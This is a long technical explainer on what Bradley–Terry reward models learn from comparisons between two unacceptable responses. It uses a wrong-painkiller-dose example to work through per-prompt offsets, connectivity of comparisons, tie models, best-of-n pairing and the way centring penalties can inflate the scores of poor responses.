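# What Bradley–Terry reward models learn from comparisons between two unacceptable responses

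## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and when are both responses bad?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgement because a language model writes too many responses during training for people to read. They usually train the reward model on preference data, which comes from a labeller, either a person or another language model, marking the better of two responses to the same prompt. They train the reward model to give the marked response the higher score.

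The labeller's mark records only which of two responses they prefer. They may find both excellent, or both unusable with one slightly less so. A both-bad pair is two unacceptable responses to the same prompt, one of which the labeller has marked as preferred. A dataset that stores only the marks does not distinguish these pairs from others. How much harm they do, if any, depends on the arithmetic of training and on how the developer later uses the scores.

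The best-known use of the scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic recipe, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects preference data and trains a reward model on that data. The language model then writes responses, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can instead reward the language model for passing the check. Many requests, such as one for an engaging story, can't be checked this way (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

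Developers also use scores to filter training data. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and trained Meta's Llama 2 language models further on the responses they kept. A variant keeps every response whose score is above a fixed threshold. After training, a developer can use the same scores for best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and showing the user only the one with the highest score.

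### From a mark to a score

To train on comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects scores with preferences. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. For reward models, developers take the score to be the logarithm of the strength, so that a score can be any number, positive or negative. A line of algebra then turns the fraction into

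p = σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the response that the labeller preferred (w for "winner"), r_l is the score of the other response (l for "loser"), and p is the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the winner. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score gap is r_w − r_l.

Training adjusts the reward model so as to lower a loss, a number that is large when the predictions fit the labels badly. For one pair the loss is

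loss = −log p

with the natural logarithm, and training minimises its average over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose the winner scores 3 and the loser 2, a gap of 1. Then e^(−1) is 0.368, p is 1/1.368 = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. In other words, the reward model gives the labeller's actual choice a 73% chance. Equal scores would mean p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. With the order the wrong way round, a gap of −1, p would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. A gap of 3 brings the loss down to 0.049, so a pair keeps pushing its gap wider, though with less and less to gain.

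The formula uses only the gap between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt (a per-prompt offset) does not change the loss.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It processes the prompt together with one response at a time. Training compares the scores of two responses, but afterwards, as Touvron and colleagues point out, the model can score a single response on its own. This is convenient, but it is also where much of the trouble with pairs of bad responses starts, because the developer trains the model on differences between scores and then uses the individual scores.

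Some datasets record how much better the winner is, which adds information about the distance between the two responses but not about whether either is any good. An annotator can honestly mark one dangerous response "significantly better" than another. The Llama 2 annotators graded each preference on four steps, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Touvron and colleagues turned the grade into a margin, larger for stronger preferences, and subtracted it from the score gap before applying the logistic function. With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.313, so training has to open a wider gap.

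### Two wrong doses

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child with a fever. Answer A names a dose three times too high and adds that the parent should see a doctor. Answer B names the same dose without that advice. Both answers are unacceptable, but a labeller who has to pick one will sensibly pick A, and the dataset then records A as the winner. If the reward model scores A at 3 and B at 2, its loss on the pair is 0.313, as above. The label carries no information about the dose, because both answers give the same wrong one.

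Comparisons by clinicians suggest that the case is plausible. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied the judgements of more than 700 clinicians, who compared pairs of medical answers without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, with negative ratings for unsafe or misleading content. In 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness ratings, the preferred answer had a lower rating than the rejected one only 4.0% of the time. But in 46.0% of comparisons the preferred answer rated no higher, so something other than harmlessness decided the choice. That 46.0% includes pairs of two safe answers, so it is not a count of pairs in which both were bad. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

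One of their results does not quite fit the example. Refusals and "escalation" (roughly, advice to seek care) predicted almost nothing about which answer won. Few answers contained either, so this is only weak evidence that clinicians do not care about such advice. But it does mean that the example assumes A beats B, without a finding to support it.

### Where both-bad pairs come from

Hard prompts are the most obvious reason that both responses in a pair are bad. If a model gets most answers wrong, many pairs will contain two wrong answers. On questions about electrocardiograms, Elhassan and colleagues found that 89.9% of 1,226 responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy. However those responses are paired, if each is used once, at least 79% of the pairs will have no acceptable member, because there are too few good responses to put one in every pair. The problem is milder in web programming.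 LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, a 2025 report on a site where visitors compare two web applications built by language models, reports that 18% of votes were "both bad", compared with 16% in the organisation's general chat arena. The usual reasons were code that would not compile and calls to libraries that did not exist or that the model had not imported.

Adversarial prompts, which try to draw a harmful response out of a model, can also produce pairs in which both responses are bad. Llama 2's safety annotators had instructions to concentrate on such prompts. Each annotator then compared responses from two variants of the model, and an attack that works on one variant will probably often work on the other.

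Weak models also produce pairs in which both responses are bad. Wang and colleagues note that the first general-purpose preference datasets drew on a narrow selection of models that were weak by the standards of May 2025. As models improve, both-bad pairs surely become rarer if the prompts and the standard stay fixed, but human standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A typical model from the last month would score about 78% against a typical model from the first, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in the first month and 20.6% in the last. For the same two unchanged models, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and controlling for the language, content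 and difficulty of the prompts barely changed that figure.

Their explanation is a small model of the voter. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and t the quality below which the voter rejects an answer. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < t

that is, when even the better answer falls short. A rise in t, or a sharper eye for flaws, which lowers both q's, will produce more such votes with no change in the answers. Whether a pair is both-bad therefore depends on the labeller as well as on the responses. The preference between the two is steadier: in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not move, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.91 points a month. The wrong-dose answers would fail under any sane threshold, but a vague or outdated answer might pass in one year and fail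 in the next, and still beat the same rival both times.

Two bad responses become a both-bad pair only if a labeller picks a winner. Touvron and colleagues required their annotators to pick one. Chatbot Arena gives its voters an outside option, a "neither" choice that lets them reject every response shown. HelpSteer3-Preference also lets annotators answer that neither response is valid, and Wang and colleagues drop any sample with even one such answer.

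### How common they are

The annotators of Llama 2's safety data chose between two responses and also labelled whether each was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs and both were safe in 47%. In the other 18%, the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer response. Pairs of two unsafe responses therefore outnumbered linking comparisons, which are those between an acceptable and an unacceptable response to the same prompt, by about two to one.

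Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a far higher share in another safety dataset, the public PKU-SafeRLHF. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge every response in 43,452 pairs. It judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected ones safe. In 16.0% of pairs, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. These figures imply that both responses were unsafe in about 82% of pairs. Kumar and colleagues call the safety labels "effectively inverted", which seems too strong. Labeling the safer of two harmful responses as preferred is correct, and it misleads only people who take "preferred" to mean "safe".

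The prompts, models and judges all differed, so the gap between 35% and 82% isn't evidence of a trend. The same audit also found large differences between datasets. In HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic comparison dataset, the judge rated 87.2% of the *rejected* responses safe, so at most about 13% of the pairs can contain two unsafe responses.

The shares are lower in ordinary use, where "bad" covers every kind of failure, not just danger. Chen and colleagues count 17.0% "both are bad" votes over the whole period, with monthly figures between 13.8% and 20.6%. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a four-day vote, held online and at the COLM 2026 conference, in which 129 of 1,291 valid votes (10%) were "both are bad". The sample is small and the voters were probably unusual. If voters had been forced to choose a winner, each of these votes would have produced a both-bad pair. A developer who collects everyday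 comparisons without a "both are bad" option should probably expect such pairs to make up roughly a tenth to a fifth of the data, and they can be the majority when the prompts are adversarial.

At those shares, the effect of both-bad pairs on the scores matters. Does beating a worse answer inflate a mediocre answer's score, so that answer A, with its wrong dose and its advice to see a doctor, scores close to answers that have the dose right? Do both-bad pairs distort scores between prompts, so that a 3 on the fever question and a 3 on a question about train times stand for different quality? If a developer returns every response that scores above a single threshold, does the threshold fail? In the example, failure would be a false acceptance, meaning that the system scores an unacceptable response as acceptable and returns it, giving the parent the wrong dose.

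## What does a comparison of two bad responses tell the model?

The label comparing the two wrong-dose answers records that answer A, which advises seeing a doctor, is better than answer B. It does not measure how either answer compares with a good one, and a short proof shows why.

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and let C(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. If r(x, y) + C(x) replaces r(x, y) everywhere, the score gap of a pair becomes

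[r(x, y_w) + C(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + C(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The gaps are all unchanged, so the predicted probabilities σ(r_w − r_l) and their product, the likelihood, are unchanged too.

The per-prompt offset C(x) could be +10 for the fever question and −10 for a question about train times, and the model would fit the preference labels equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same proof and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. More labels of the same kind do not determine the offset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the learned scores approach the true ones, but only up to an additive constant.

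When statisticians rank chess players with the Bradley–Terry model, the arbitrary constant in the scores is harmless. The whole list shares one constant, which they usually remove by making the scores sum to zero, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) do in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. A reward model has a separate constant for every prompt, because labellers normally compare only responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models by methods such as taking the median or minimum of their scores. Two models can fit the same labels equally well with different constants, so the minimum may just select the model with the lower constant.

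### Two pairs with the same loss

Suppose the true quality of every answer were known on an absolute scale, where 0 is barely acceptable. Answer A is at −3 and answer B is at −4. There are also two good answers to the fever question. Answer C, at 4, gives the right dose and explains how long to wait before the next one. Answer D, at 3, gives only the right dose.

A labeller compares A with B and C with D. The true scores differ by 1 in each pair, so a reward model that had learned the true scale would predict each winner with probability 0.731, at a loss of 0.313 per pair. A reward model that scores both winners at 0.5 and both losers at −0.5 has the same gaps and therefore the same losses. It fits the two labels equally well, even though it gives the wrong dose with advice the same score as the right dose with instructions.

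The loss would also be the same if A scored 3, B scored 2, C scored −2 and D scored −3. These scores are even worse, because both wrong doses score above both right ones.

### Connected groups of responses

We can see which scores the data can determine by drawing each response to a prompt as a point and joining two points with a line whenever a labeller has compared them. The fever question then has two separate groups, A–B and C–D. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the score difference between any two responses that a labeller has compared, so each connected group has its own free constant. In general, if m responses form k connected groups, the labels give information about m − k independent score differences and leave k constants free.

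Suppose the labeller now compares A and B with a thousand more wrong doses. The labels may put all the bad responses in a sensible order, but raising or lowering all their scores by the same amount would still fit those labels equally well. Both-bad pairs alone therefore can't determine how a bad response scores relative to a good one, however many pairs there are.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. They prove that Bradley–Terry training fits scores so that the predicted preferences are as close as possible to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data and weighted by how often each pair appears. A pair that never appears, such as A against D, therefore has no weight.

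If labellers also compare D with A, that comparison connects the two groups, and only one arbitrary constant remains. Suppose the labels put the gap between D and A at its true value of 6. Then the four scores must be 4, 3, −3 and −4, plus some constant. They could be 104, 103, 97 and 96, or −1, −2, −8 and −9. In the second case, the right dose correctly scores far above the wrong one but still below zero. More comparisons among responses to this prompt can't rule that out. That requires a different kind of label, one that sets a zero point for the scores.

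If D against A is the only comparison between the two groups, the size of the good–bad gap depends entirely on the labels for that comparison, and a thousand extra both-bad pairs add no information about it. Han and colleagues describe the general case with an electrical network in which each comparison acts as a resistor. The main term in their bound on the error of an estimated gap grows with the effective resistance between the two responses. Comparisons that create extra routes between the responses lower this resistance, but extra comparisons on one side of a single link don't change the link's resistance. Their theorem is about large, well-connected sets of items, so for a handful of answers to one prompt it serves more as an illustration than as a guarantee.

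A real reward model computes each score from the response's text instead of storing a separate score for each response. What it learns from other prompts will therefore set the score levels that the labels leave undetermined, correctly or not. The groups show only what the labels determine.

Pukdee and colleagues' measure of connectivity allows for this. It depends on how much two scoring functions that the model could represent can differ on the test responses while nearly agreeing on the training pairs. When it is near zero, they can disagree badly on the test responses despite that agreement. The researchers trained four versions of a small output layer on top of a fixed language model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on general-purpose comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset.

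| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP (posts from Reddit) | 15.14 | 78.4% |

PKU-SafeRLHF has by far the lowest connectivity, and Kumar and colleagues' audit implies that about 82% of its pairs contain two unsafe responses. The experiment does not support blaming those pairs, since HH-RLHF has few of them and did no better. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low figures for both safety datasets to their subject matter, which differs from that of the test.

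### The order is clear, the size of the gap often is not

When both responses are bad, a correct label determines which one is better, but not by how much.

Suppose the only data about two answers is the label "A beats B". If g is A's score minus B's, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), which keeps falling as g rises and never reaches a minimum. As *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, the loss treats the labelled preference as certain, and the model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite gap. Repeating the label a hundred times doesn't change this. The loss therefore favours scoring "the same wrong dose, but with advice" ever further above "the same wrong dose", just as it would for a cure against a poison.

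Disagreement makes the gap finite. If a fraction f of labellers prefers A, the average loss is

−f log σ(g) − (1 − f) log σ(−g)

and setting its derivative to zero gives σ(g) = f, or g = log(f / (1 − f)). If 60 of 100 labellers prefer A, the gap is 0.41. With 73 it is almost exactly 1, and with 99 it is 4.6. So under the Bradley–Terry model the gap measures how reliably people prefer A, which need not match how much it matters. Labellers might agree almost unanimously that one wrong dose has better spelling.

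The disagreement can also involve different pairs. Each label can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite best fit exists, and is unique apart from the constant, only if there is a path along the arrows from every response to every other. Han and colleagues build on this result. A single label for A over B gives an arrow from A to B but no path back. A label for B over A would provide one, and so would two labels in which B beats some answer E and E beats A.

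Labellers probably agree most on linking comparisons when one answer is good and the other is dangerous. If no one ever prefers a bad answer to a good one, the data put the good group higher without limiting how much higher. Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. This makes sense as a way of removing mistakes, but it also removes the only direct labels that could have kept those gaps finite. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing responses of fairly similar quality because estimates of a gap also become unstable as the preference approaches certainty.

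In practice no trained reward model outputs infinity. Its training data may include hundreds of prompts on which one bad answer adds advice to see a doctor and the other does not. If labellers disagree across those prompts, that limits the gap between the two scores on each one. Developers also stop training early. Lambert writes that the most common practice is a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Developers may instead add a penalty on large gaps, called regularisation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that one such penalty guarantees a finite optimum.

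The resulting number deserves some suspicion, though, because it also depends on a penalty that the developer chooses. With the same two answers and the same single label for A over B, the best gap g is 1.18 when the penalty added to the loss is 0.1 × g², and 2.82 when it is 0.01 × g².

### A tie is not a verdict of "both bad"

Some developers let labellers declare a tie, and it may seem natural to record two useless answers that way. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, but it has extensions that do. One is Roger Davidson's model from 1970, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts to language models. It gives the probability of a tie as

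P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + 2ν)

where ν sets how common ties are overall. With ν = 1, the probability is 50% at a gap of 0 and 14% at a gap of 5. Only the gap appears in the formula, so the proof at the start of this section applies to ties as well. A tie between two answers at −3 and a tie between two answers at 4 have the same effect, which is to pull the gap towards zero. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on reward models for generated video, reports this effect in training: the standard loss often left sizeable gaps between tied videos, and a loss that models ties brought those gaps close to zero.

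A gap of zero is also wrong for many both-bad pairs. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for ties and for "both are bad", and Chen and colleagues examined how votes changed as voters became harsher on the same pairs of models. The share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely moved. Voters who would once have picked one of the two answers seem to have started rejecting both, and recording those votes as ties would erase a preference that the voters may still have had.

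Draws may not be good evidence that two models are equal. Chatbot Arena's rating method counted a draw as one win and one loss, which shrinks the gap between the models' ratings. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 1–3%. Draws were more common on very easy questions, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings.

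### Choosing the pairs chooses the target

Developers often choose which responses labellers compare, and that choice affects both the connections and the scores that training aims for. In one common method, based on best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n candidates, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either a random other candidate or the worst one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs.

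They begin with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh sample, independent of the n candidates. The target score of a response is then

log(probability of being the best of n / probability of being a single sample) + c(x)

where c(x) is the per-prompt offset again. Suppose the language model has ten equally likely answers to the fever question and n is 4. The best of the ten wins whenever it turns up among the four candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. It has a 10% chance of being any single sample, so its target is log 3.44 = 1.24. The answer ranked fifth from the bottom wins with probability 0.5⁴ − 0.4⁴, or 3.7%, and its target is −1.00.

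The calculation uses only each answer's rank among the model's own answers to that prompt, not how good the answer is. If all ten answers name a wrong dose, the least bad one still gets 1.24, the same score as the best of ten excellent answers to another prompt, apart from offsets that the data do not determine.

In the versions that developers use, the judge always rates the chosen response above the rejected one, so the labels contain no disagreement. Pukdee and colleagues confirm that without a limit on the scores, the best fit is infinite. With a limit, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified versions as n grows.

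A larger n also changes the mix of pairs. Suppose one answer in five is acceptable and samples are independent. With n = 2, 64% of pairs are both-bad and 32% are linking comparisons. If the developer instead pairs the best of eight candidates with the worst, only 17% are both-bad and nearly all the rest are linking comparisons. But as n grows, this pairing approaches comparing only the best possible answer with the worst, so the labels give little information about where mediocre answers rank. Target gaps grow in proportion to n, which makes the order easier to learn from few labels, but connectivity can shrink exponentially.

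The experiments support part of this trade-off. On synthetic data, n = 2 matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it beat n = 8 by up to 10 percent. On real prompts, a larger n helped when pairs were scarce and never hurt when there were more. On these prompts, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2 but required twice as much generated text.

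Pukdee and colleagues also varied the quality of the candidates. In their formula, the gap between two responses widens when more of the language model's output ranks between them. For safety, they therefore recommend including many mediocre candidates, flawed but not obviously dangerous, to widen the gap between harmful and acceptable responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with n = 4, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy most clearly, and sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Their explanation fits these results, but others could too, because extra low-scoring candidates change the mix of both-bad pairs and linking comparisons at the same time, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

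## Does preferring the less bad response inflate its score?

If answers A and B give the same wrong dose but only A advises seeing a doctor, a labeller may prefer A. Training on that label raises A's score relative to B's, which is the intended effect and isn't inflation. Scores for a prompt have no fixed zero, so A's rise matters only if it also brings A's score closer to those of the good answers, or past them.

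The Bradley–Terry loss does not inherently raise the scores of both-bad pairs as a whole, but it can still lead the model to score A above a correct answer when no comparison in the data penalises the wrong dose. Two common changes to training directly raise the winners' scores in these pairs.

### Equal and opposite pushes

Imagine first that every response has its own score, which training can move without touching any other. Training works in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, meaning how fast the loss changes as each score changes, and moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair the gradient is

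∂loss/∂r_w = −(1 − p)

∂loss/∂r_l = +(1 − p)

A step of size η raises the winner's score by η(1 − p) and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so their average doesn't change. Here 1 − p is the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite label, so surprising labels change the scores more.

Suppose A and B start at their true scores from the earlier example, −3 and −4. Then p is 0.731, and a step of size 1 moves them to −2.73 and −4.27. A's score rises slightly but remains far below those of the two responses with the right doses, which score 3 and 4. Further steps on the same label widen the gap between A and B but leave their average at −3.5.

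If every score starts at zero instead, the bad pair's average stays at zero, and so does the average of the good pair, C (the right dose with instructions) and D (the right dose alone). After equal training on both pairs, A has the same score as C and a higher score than D. A can outscore D without any rise in the bad pair's average because the loss never lowered that average.

### How one step changes the scores of other responses

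A real reward model typically computes its scores as

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the representation, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the response, and u is a list of weights, one for each number. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose for now that training changes only u. One step on a pair adds η(1 − p)(h_w − h_l) to u, so the score of any third response z, to this prompt or another, changes by

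Δr_z = η(1 − p) h_z · (h_w − h_l)

The score of z rises if its representation has a larger dot product with the winner's than with the loser's. Features common to the winner and loser, including prompt features and shared faults, cancel in h_w − h_l. A and B both give the wrong dose, so comparing them does not change the weight on "wrong dose."

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also with the representations held fixed. If training changes the network too, the formula gains extra terms that depend on the architecture. Their experiments trained the whole network to test whether the predictions still held. In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training pairs labeled four ways of agreeing as preferred over four ways of disagreeing. The trained reward models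 always ranked paraphrased agreement above paraphrased disagreement, even though the paraphrases used different words.

This suggests that a win raises the scores of responses with similar meaning more than those with similar wording. If so, A's win should also raise the scores of other responses that tell a parent to see a doctor. But agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart. When Razin and colleagues trained reward models on general chat data and then paraphrased or translated the test responses, accuracy fell.

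The formula does not hold for implicit reward models, which have no scoring layer. Their score for a response depends on how much training has changed the language model's probability of writing it. On the same agreement test, they ranked the paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time, apparently because raising the score of one phrasing had lowered the scores of others with the same meaning. The rest of this section is about reward models with a scoring layer.

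### The painkiller example with numbers

To see the formula at work, describe each answer by four features, each either present (1) or absent (0).

| Answer | Medical prompt | Wrong dose | Advice to see a doctor | Correct dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four weights start at zero and the step size η is 1. On the pair "A over B", p is 0.5 and only the advice feature differs, so its weight becomes 0.5 and the other weights stay at zero. A now scores 0.5, while B and D both score 0, so the wrong dose with advice outscores the right dose without it. Repeating the step widens the gap, and after five steps on this pair A scores 1.60 while D still scores 0. An answer with both the right dose and the advice would score the same as A at every step.

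The pair's average score also rose from 0 to 0.25 after the first step. When responses share weights, the pushes on their scores are generally not equal and opposite. The average changes by η(1 − p)(|h_w|² − |h_l|²)/2, where |h| is the length of a representation, so it rises when the winner's representation is longer than the loser's. A's representation is longer here because A has one more feature than B.

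The reward model has correctly learned that advice to see a doctor improves an answer. But a wrong dose does not lower the score, because the training data included no comparison in which the dose made a difference.

Suppose we add a linking comparison in which the labeller prefers D to A. The reward model currently scores D 0.5 below A, so 1 − p is 0.622 and the step is large. The weight on the correct dose rises to 0.622, and the weight on the wrong dose falls to −0.622. The weight on advice also falls, from 0.5 to −0.122, because A has the advice and D does not. Another step on "A over B" then raises the advice weight to 0.408.

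| After a step on | D (right dose) | A (wrong dose, advice) | B (wrong dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D over A | 0.62 | −0.74 | −0.62 |
| A over B again | 0.62 | −0.21 | −0.62 |

After the linking comparison, A scores below B, as if advice to see a doctor were a fault. The second step on the both-bad pair corrects that. In this example, the linking comparison teaches the reward model about the dose, and the both-bad pair shows that the advice was not why A lost to D. Training from zero on the linking comparison alone would put D at 0.5, B at −0.5 and A at −1.

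Longer training does not restore the true gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues use an earlier theorem for the case where the representations are fixed, the steps are small and the weights can satisfy every label. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle to those of the smallest weights that satisfy every label by a margin of at least 1. For "A over B" and "D over A", that puts the scores of D, A and B in the proportions 1 : 0 : −1. A ends up halfway between the right dose (D) and the bare wrong dose (B), although its true score is six points below D's and only one point above B's. A's score is inflated in this sense even with a linking comparison and the correct order. This happens because the labels never disagree, so they carry no information about the size of either gap.

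### When the decisive difference is a single digit

The example gives the dose and the advice equal prominence. In real text, a wrong dose may differ from the right one by a single digit, while advice to see a doctor takes a whole sentence. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show why this matters. The size of the step that a pair causes in u is proportional to

(1 − p) ‖h_w − h_l‖

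where the second factor is the distance between the two representations. Two responses that look nearly alike to the network therefore cause a small step, even if the reward model has them in the wrong order.

On RewardBench, a public set of test pairs for reward models, pairs with similar score gaps had larger gradients when the representations of their two responses were farther apart. Reasoning pairs, in which the two responses may be almost identical except for one error, had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. The representations were much farther apart in pairs about safety or general chat.

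The painkiller example changes considerably if the network represents the dose weakly. If the two dose features have a value of 0.1 instead of 1, the same three steps leave D at 0.01, A at 0.40 and B at −0.01. A still outscores D by a wide margin, even though the data include a linking comparison in which D is labeled better than A. More training would eventually correct the order, since one set of weights can satisfy both labels, but developers usually make only one pass through the data.

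Xie and colleagues propose dividing each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, measured relative to a running average. They trained two small language models as reward models on each of two datasets. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose in all four cases, by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, while the change in safety accuracy ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 2.5. The method seems to help with linking comparisons decided by a small detail, but it would give the same boost to a pair of bad responses that differ only in a comma, because it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

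### The centring penalty

To make the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the centring penalty, an extra term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Written as a loss to be minimised, it is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + λ(r_w + r_l)²

where λ is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in a quantity to be maximised, which would encourage large sums, but their stated aim requires the form above.) The Bradley–Terry part depends only on the score gap, so the penalty is free to choose the level. It favours putting the winner at half the gap above zero and the loser at half the gap below. Reward models that learn the same gaps from the same pairs then also agree on the offset.

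The centring penalty is still in use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which pairs of responses are worth labelling. It puts several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. Suppose five of these networks score A at −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and each scores B exactly one point lower. All five give A the same one-point lead, so they predict the same preference, yet the standard deviation of A's scores is 2. The penalty removes such offsets, so that the spread reflects real disagreement about the comparison.

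An inflated score level probably does little harm in that system, because it uses the scores only to choose between responses to the same prompt. Melikidze and colleagues also separately train the reward model they evaluate at the end, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The shift in level does harm when someone reads the level as a sign of quality. With the same true scores as before and λ = 0.01, A and B, at −3 and −4, have a sum of −7 and incur a penalty of 0.49, which is more than their Bradley–Terry loss of 0.313. Moving them to 0.5 and −0.5 removes the penalty without changing the Bradley–Terry loss. C and D, at 4 and 3, incur the same penalty and also end up at 0.5 and −0.5. A, the winner of the bad pair, has gone up by 3.5, and D, the loser of the good pair, has gone down by 3.5, so A now scores one point above D instead of six points below.

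The plain loss allows this outcome but does not favour it over any other. A reward model that has learned from other prompts that wrong doses are bad could score both A and B low, but the centring penalty discourages this.

Linking comparisons partly offset the penalty's effect. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of comparisons of A with B, C with D, and D with A, and that labellers disagree as often as the true scores imply. With free scores and λ = 0.01, the best fit is 1.76 for C, 1.03 for D, −1.03 for A and −1.76 for B. The order is right and both wrong doses are below zero. But the gap between good and bad responses shrinks most. The gap between D and A falls from 6 to about 2.1, while the gap between A and B falls only from 1 to 0.73.

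Developers can easily add the penalty to a single reward model, which has no ensemble to align. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, includes it as an option that is off by default, with an example weight of 0.01. The manual describes it as a way to give the scores an average of zero, which people often do by subtracting the model's average score. Subtracting one overall average moves every score by the same amount and leaves A exactly as far below D as before, whereas the centring penalty moves each pair separately and so can change that gap.

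Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a gentler penalty, the square of the average score over a batch (the group of pairs that training processes in one step). In a batch with A, B, C and D at their true scores, the average is zero and there is no penalty. If eight pairs in ten are like A and B and the other two are like C and D, the average is −2.1. Raising every score by 2.1 removes the penalty and puts A at −0.9, nearer to zero than it should be but still well below D.

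Published tests of these penalties mostly measure whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the centring penalty at weights from 0 to 0.1 on a reward model that handles both images and text, and left it out of their default training. Hong and colleagues report that the batch version improved accuracy on complex preference tasks by more than 5%. Xie and colleagues added it to a smaller model, which averaged 72.23% accuracy on RewardBench with it and 72.25% without it. A ranking test that included the pair would detect A scoring above D on the same prompt, but it would miss a wrong dose scoring 0.5 on one prompt while a right dose scores −0.5 on another.

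### Treating "preferred" as "good"

The other change that inflates scores is to drop the pairing. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes training an ordinary classifier on single responses, labelling each one as having won or lost its comparison. The loss for a pair becomes

loss = −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

A reward model can also be trained as a classifier, without the structure of the Bradley–Terry model. Its score then estimates the log-odds that a response beats a random opponent. The argument for this approach is that a developer who uses scores to pick responses only needs them to rank the responses correctly, which a classifier can learn to do.

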